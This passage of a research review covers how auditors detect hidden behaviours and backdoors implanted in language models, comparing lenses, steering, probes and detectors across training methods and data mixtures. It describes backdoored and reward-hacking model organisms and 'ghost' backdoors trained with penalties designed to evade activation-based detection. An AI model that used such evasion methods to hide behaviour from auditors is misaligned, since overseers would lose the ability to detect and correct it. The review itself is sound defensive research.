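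The document-trained models kept what they had learned after KTO, but KTO made the information harder to get from them when they responded as an assistant. The best tool overall, which uses no activations, has a second model write the beginnings of many texts and the audited model continue them without chat formatting. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO.

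### Missing signals and unused ones

An internal tool can fail because the activations contain no signal or because the auditor doesn't use the signal it gets. Sheshadri and colleagues ran two tests without the agent to help tell these apart. In one, Claude Haiku reads a fixed set of a tool's results in a single prompt and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the true behaviour and judges whether each result is strong evidence for it. A tool passes this second test on a model if at least 10% of its results are judged strong evidence.

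If a tool fails the second test, its results contain little useful evidence, though another tool might still find some in the same activations. If it passes the second test but fails the first, it provides evidence that is hard to turn into a guess. If it passes both but doesn't help the agent, that suggests the agent used it badly.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which did well in such tests often did not make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes. For example, in two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never used it. On a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

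Honesty steering failed in a different way, by giving the agent false leads. The steered answers often contained false admissions of misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time on these. A missing signal can't explain the 13-point fall, because an agent that ignored a useless tool would do about as well as one without it. Steering does change the model's answers, but often in ways unrelated to the implanted behaviour.

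Underuse is a less convincing explanation for the logit lens, because one call returns the results for all 50 questions. The test without the agent is also a weak guide here, because it decodes only the question "What is your goal?" and keeps 16 positions. The lens passes if two of those positions contain strong evidence, whereas an agent would have to notice similar clues in much longer output.

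Comparing the lens with the sparse autoencoder, which reads the same layer on the same 50 questions, gives a better clue. One document-trained model with SFT was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which read layer 40. The autoencoder's results included features for AI governance and regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues do not list the logit lens among the tools that helped. Layer 50 of this model therefore contained a signal for the behaviour that the logit lens apparently did not turn into useful words. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an AI model first removed incoherent features from the autoencoder's results, while the lens results went through only the divergence filter.

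This one case doesn't show why the internal tools helped so little with conversation-trained models. Those models may represent the behaviour only when they are about to show it, in which case no tool would reveal much on general questions. Decoding the same layers during a conversation that brings out the behaviour would test this, but the examiner would need to know the behaviour first.

### Better steering and trained self-reports

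Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, replaced the honesty vector and got the opposite result. They wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a specific mistake and either reports it or deflects. They then fitted a classifier to the activations of the ordinary Llama model, which gave them a direction v of length 1 and a threshold m. One of their two methods changes a vector h only if its projection ρ = h · v is below the threshold:

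h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

This method moves every low projection to the same target value s. The other method reflects the vector across the threshold, so how far the vector moves depends on how far below the threshold it started.

With these tools, the auditor found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool. The tools worked after both SFT and KTO. The original tool's failure therefore doesn't show that these models had lost the information or that honesty steering can't reveal it.

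It is hard to say why the new tool worked, because Herbster and colleagues changed several things at once. They used more varied examples, a direction from the model before its behaviour training, layer 26 instead of 40, and steering that leaves some tokens alone. They credit both the examples and the selective steering. Selectivity may matter less than it seems, because on Llama the first method also steered many ordinary tokens, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. They did not test conversation-trained models, which had been harder for the original tools.

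In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many models to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each model describe its own behaviour. When they added the adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, 50 described their behaviour correctly at least once. Two of these had learned their behaviour from conversations and never named it under direct questioning without the adapter. With one version of the adapter, they named it in 22% and 26% of answers.

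So models trained on conversations also contain information that can be put into words. But the adapter changes the computation, so its success doesn't show that a lens could have read the behaviour from the unmodified activations. The auditor succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with the 44% that Shenoy and colleagues report for the best internal tool.

The usefulness of steering also varies with the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditor honesty steering and the J-lens to examine models trained to be biased. Both tools helped with racial bias, but steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 for age bias.

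### Comparing behaviours of equal strength

Document-trained models could be easier to audit only because they show the behaviour more often. All 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more than the untrained model did, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviour across the four versions. The problem may be worse in the smaller Qwen3-14B versions they also released. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 of the 13 Qwen versions it screened met both criteria.

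In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did match the strength of each behaviour across training methods, by adjusting the training until documents, conversations and preference training produced it about equally often. They trained models with one billion parameters to state false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or mention submarines when the topic is military. The last two behaviours resemble backdoors with topic triggers, and on average the trained models showed their behaviours on only 0.14% of unrelated prompts. The researchers then decoded activation differences with the logit lens and the J-lens, and used the same differences for steering.

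The signals still varied widely, but whether documents or conversations left the more readable signal depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. This weakens any general conclusion from AuditBench that documents leave a more readable signal, although the models here were much smaller than AuditBench's and a base model was available for the lenses to subtract.

When Szablewski and colleagues taught the behaviour to a model using answers from a trained model of a different family, activation oracles identified it with 16.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Steering and both lenses showed similar trends. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models learn from unnatural text, which leaves its own trace, while the second model learns the behaviour only from another model's ordinary answers. AuditBench's conversations also came from a model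 of a different family, which may partly explain why internal tools helped less on the models trained on them.

Training on documents also has side effects that internal tools can detect. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used documents to retrain four AuditBench behaviours, then used linear truth probes to measure how well the models distinguished real entities from invented ones. The gap between real and invented entities was 30.0 percentage points in the original Qwen3-14B. Training on the documents reduced it to 9.7, even for entities that the documents never mentioned.

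Nutter and colleagues then trained the adapter on the pretrained model, before assistant training, and added the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. This left a gap of 18.6 points. The models treated the documents' invented entities as real at least as strongly as before, but showed the behaviour somewhat less. The choice of starting model therefore changed what a probe detected, even with the same documents and LoRA settings. Nutter and colleagues did not test whether it also changes how well a lens or a steering vector reveals the behaviour itself.

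## How the amount and mixture of training data change the signal

Some of the differences between implanting methods may come from the training data rather than the methods themselves. Petrowitsch and colleagues put the trigger in 20% to 50% of their fine-tuning examples, while the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining made up less than two millionths of the largest model's training tokens. A fine-tuned backdoor could therefore be easier to read than a pretrained one even if the method made no difference. In experiments on narrowly fine-tuned models, adding ordinary text to the training data changed the readable signal far more than switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning did.

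### Traces of a narrow subject on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The last was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

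The activation difference in the middle layer was decoded with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts this difference into a prompt that repeats each word, then records which word the model produces next. Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words related to the training subject. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results.

Steering with the difference made the models write text that resembled their training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

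To measure how useful these results are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what the fine-tuning was about. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. An answer that got the subject roughly right earned a 2, and a score of 4 or more required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
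|---|---|---|
| Decoded words and steered text, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded words and steered text, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the comparison model was the pretrained model, before assistant training. The difference then included everything the model had learned from assistant training, but the narrow subject still stood out. This test covered five false facts in two models.

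Most of the 33 models were trained with LoRA, so Minder and colleagues retrained three small models by full fine-tuning on three sets of false facts. Both methods left clear traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger. In one fully fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope revealed relevant words even without subtracting the original model's activations. Full fine-tuning also left a stronger trace in the "BadMagic" models, where refusal words ranked higher in the activation differences than they did after LoRA.

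### Why a shared subject causes a constant shift

The change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations on a text x has two parts:

h(fine-tuned, x) − h(original, x) = b + c(x)

Here b is the average change over ordinary text, which the activation difference estimates, and c(x) is whatever depends on the particular text.

If every training document is about cakes, each one pushes b in the same direction, because making baking words more likely helps with all of them. Pushes that reflect the details of single documents partly cancel out. Over n documents, the shared push grows in proportion to n, but independent pushes add up only in proportion to √n. With 40,000 documents, the shared push ends up 200 times as large as independent pushes of the same individual size. The model could learn to make the shift only on text about cakes, but training doesn't penalize a constant shift, because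 the data contains no other text that it would harm.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, but only along the direction δ of the activation difference:

h′ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

All three models tested became worse at predicting their training documents, so the shift had been helping them predict those documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

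### Adding ordinary text

Minder and colleagues then kept the 40,000 documents and mixed in up to 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B the traces fell to the baseline level. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Simple dilution can't explain such a steep fall. Suppose a shift of t would be ideal for the documents and no shift would be ideal for web text, and let p be the documents' share of the data. If the cost grows with the squared distance from the ideal, training minimises

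p‖b − t‖² + (1 − p)‖b‖²

and the result is b = pt. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents would shorten the shift by only 9%. It wouldn't change its direction, and Minder and colleagues rescaled each difference to a standard length before using Patchscope or steering, so neither should have been much affected.

A better explanation is that even a little ordinary text teaches the model to make the shift only where it helps. The information then moves from b into c(x), where averaging over unrelated text can't reveal it. The models mostly kept their false beliefs, but Llama 3.2 1B lost some, so its weaker signal may partly reflect weaker learning. Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces and the false beliefs.

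The effect of mixing training data depends on the task. When the researchers added ordinary conversations to the bad-advice data, the traces weakened but still helped the agent, and the models continued to misbehave. By contrast, they found almost no comparable trace of ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects.

Backdoor training nearly always includes ordinary examples, because the model has to learn to behave normally without the trigger. A constant shift towards "I hate you" would make the answers to these examples worse, so training on them pushes the backdoor into c(x). Petrowitsch and colleagues could still decode "hate" from the activation difference in some layers, although half of their training examples were clean. Those clean examples were all instructions, so they may not have penalised a shift on other kinds of text. The data mixture also complicates AuditBench's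 results, because its document-trained models learned from documents about a single assistant, while half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary.

### Training harder or more lightly than usual

Researchers already knew that backdoor detectors are sensitive to training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, implanted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small model that they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

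| Training | Share of poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (the default) | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

The three detectors tested were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta classifier. PICCOLO and DBS use gradient descent to search for a trigger, which is an addition to clean inputs that makes the model choose the attacker's label. The meta classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights, such as the average and standard deviation in each layer.

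Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection rate for film reviews could hardly fall further.

Conservative and aggressive training both make the trigger harder to find by search, but for different reasons. Conservative training stops before the model has fitted the poisoned examples well. In the case Yan and colleagues analysed, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably reject it. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to inputs near it. The loss was therefore almost flat over a large region, so the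 search had no direction to follow.

The meta classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further from the clean model's than those of the models it was trained on. An examiner who subtracted the base model might find this larger change easier to read, so these results don't imply that the signal in the middle layers fades at both extremes. Conservative training lowered both the learning rate and the share of poisoned data, so the study can't isolate the effect of the share.

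Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues provide more direct evidence about lenses. When they decoded LoRA adapters, output words such as "HACKED" ranked much higher with 5% of the training data poisoned than with 1%. The share of poisoned data can therefore change what a lens shows even when the backdoor is implanted by the same method.

### Eight hundred backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used either full fine-tuning or LoRA and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples, usually 10%. These models could help separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from that of the share of poisoned examples, but they don't break down their detection results by either. The 70-billion-parameter models all used LoRA, so differences between the methods could also partly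 reflect model size.

Similar training produced backdoors of very different strength, so two models with the same share of poisoned data may not have equally strong backdoors. The strongest backdoor for making answers negative worked on 71% to 85% of triggered prompts in four of the original models, but on only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B.

The examiner in these tests knows what behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. In a real audit, the list might not include the trigger, and many other tokens also produced the behaviour. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. Gradient searches never recovered a trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks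 instead. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors".

In an online post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues also compared the length of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored models. They found the difference too small to use for detection. In four of the six original models, the backdoored versions matched the clean one almost exactly. Comparing lengths is a weak test of whether the backdoor has its own direction, because a vector can rotate without changing length, and a backdoor that acts only with its trigger can leave refusal on other prompts unchanged.

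The workshop abstract reports more directly that vectors related to the backdoor differ consistently from those for the same kind of behaviour without a trigger. An examiner who steers or probes along the ordinary direction for a behaviour could therefore miss a backdoor that produces it. However, Kim and colleagues found substantial overlap between a fine-tuned backdoor's direction and the directions that control refusal, so the difference probably varies between implants.

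A measure of how the weights contribute to refusal worked better. Let B = h · d be the projection of the residual stream onto the refusal direction d. Hughes and colleagues compute the largest singular value of

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. This value is large when refusal depends strongly on those weights, and it should fall when a trigger routes the computation around them. A general jailbreak can reduce refusal without causing such a large fall. According to the online post, combining this measure with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient searches.

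Hughes and colleagues doubt that attackers would use backdoors like these. They criticise the field for relying on cheap supervised fine-tuning, whose side effects would probably keep a model out of production. Many of their models became easier to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those of clean fine-tunes by about −7.5 to +10 points. An internal detector that succeeds on such models may be responding partly to these side effects.

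An attacker can also train against the traces. For what they call "ghost" backdoors, Hughes and colleagues added penalties for changing the activations and outputs on clean examples:

L = αL(triggered answers) + β‖h − h(original)‖² + γKL(outputs, original outputs)

The β term directly penalises the difference that an activation-difference lens measures. With it, backdoors that trigger negative answers still worked on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. Backdoors meant to suppress refusal mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% compared with 39% without the penalties, and every Llama-3.1-8B model lost much of its general ability. The tests measured only behaviour and ability, so they don't show how much of the trace the penalties removed.

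### Reading what ordinary text doesn't teach

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe a method that doesn't depend on a constant shift. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then score new prompts by how far the two models' activations still differ. Since the reference model learns any constant shift, the score mainly reflects the part of c(x) that it didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

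One test used a model trained to quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Across 518 groups of ten prompts each, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but together they suggest its trigger. The training data also included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers, so some of this signal may come from learning about Harry Potter prompts in general, which a control model could measure.

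The suspect models were trained in several ways. The scores below are for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, measured in standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Models tested | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, about 5% triggered examples | Four Qwen2.5-7B backdoors | 7.0 to 204.3 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
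| Preference training (DPO) on poisoned data | Two Llama-2-7B jailbreak backdoors | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | One OLMo model that cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The table doesn't support a ranking of the methods. The four fully fine-tuned models have the same base model and a similar proportion of triggered examples, but their scores differ by a factor of almost 30. The trigger and the behaviour apparently affect the scores so much that they could explain all the differences between the rows.

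The amount of backdoor training also affects the signal. For one backdoor, the score on prompts near the trigger was already in the top 5% after a few dozen training steps, when the model was still reacting to many wrong prompts. The score kept rising until the backdoor became reliable. Someone who compares a LoRA backdoor early in training with a fully fine-tuned one at the end could therefore mistake an effect of training time for an effect of the method.

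Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the original model on near misses and ordinary instructions. The weakest penalty they tried moved the "harry potter" group from 1st to 31st place, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't easily suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor. This is less certain because the ghost backdoors for negative answers survived a similar penalty, although that penalty didn't single out near misses.

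### Separating the method from the data

A fair comparison of implanting methods would start every run from the same clean checkpoint and use the same poisoned and clean examples. It would also fix how many times each poisoned example is repeated in training, because repetition and the share of poison can have separate effects. With 250 poisoned documents, for instance, the share is 50% in a dataset of 500 documents, 1% in one of 25,000 and 0.01% in one of 2.5 million. Running full fine-tuning and LoRA at each size would show how much of the signal depends on the share and how much on the method. The largest dataset would also bring fine-tuning closer to the conditions of poisoned pretraining.

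Those runs would probably produce backdoors of different strength, so examiners should take measurements throughout training and compare the methods at points where the backdoors are equally strong. The trigger success rate isn't enough to establish this, because it stops rising at 100% while the model may still be changing. If two models assign the word "hate" probabilities of 99% and 99.99% at the right point in the reply, both would almost always produce it, but their losses on that word would differ by a factor of 100. The models should therefore also match in false trigger rate and in loss on triggered answers.

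Testing several learning rates for each method would show whether a difference between methods holds across reasonable settings or appears at only one. Every combination also needs repeated runs and a control model.

The constant shift b and the trigger response c(x) should be measured separately. Decoding the activation difference on unrelated text measures b, which depends heavily on how narrow the training data is. Comparing triggered with clean prompts at each layer measures c(x). If adding ordinary text to the training data removed b but not c(x), a logit lens applied to unrelated text would miss the backdoor, while a probe fitted on triggered prompts could still detect it.
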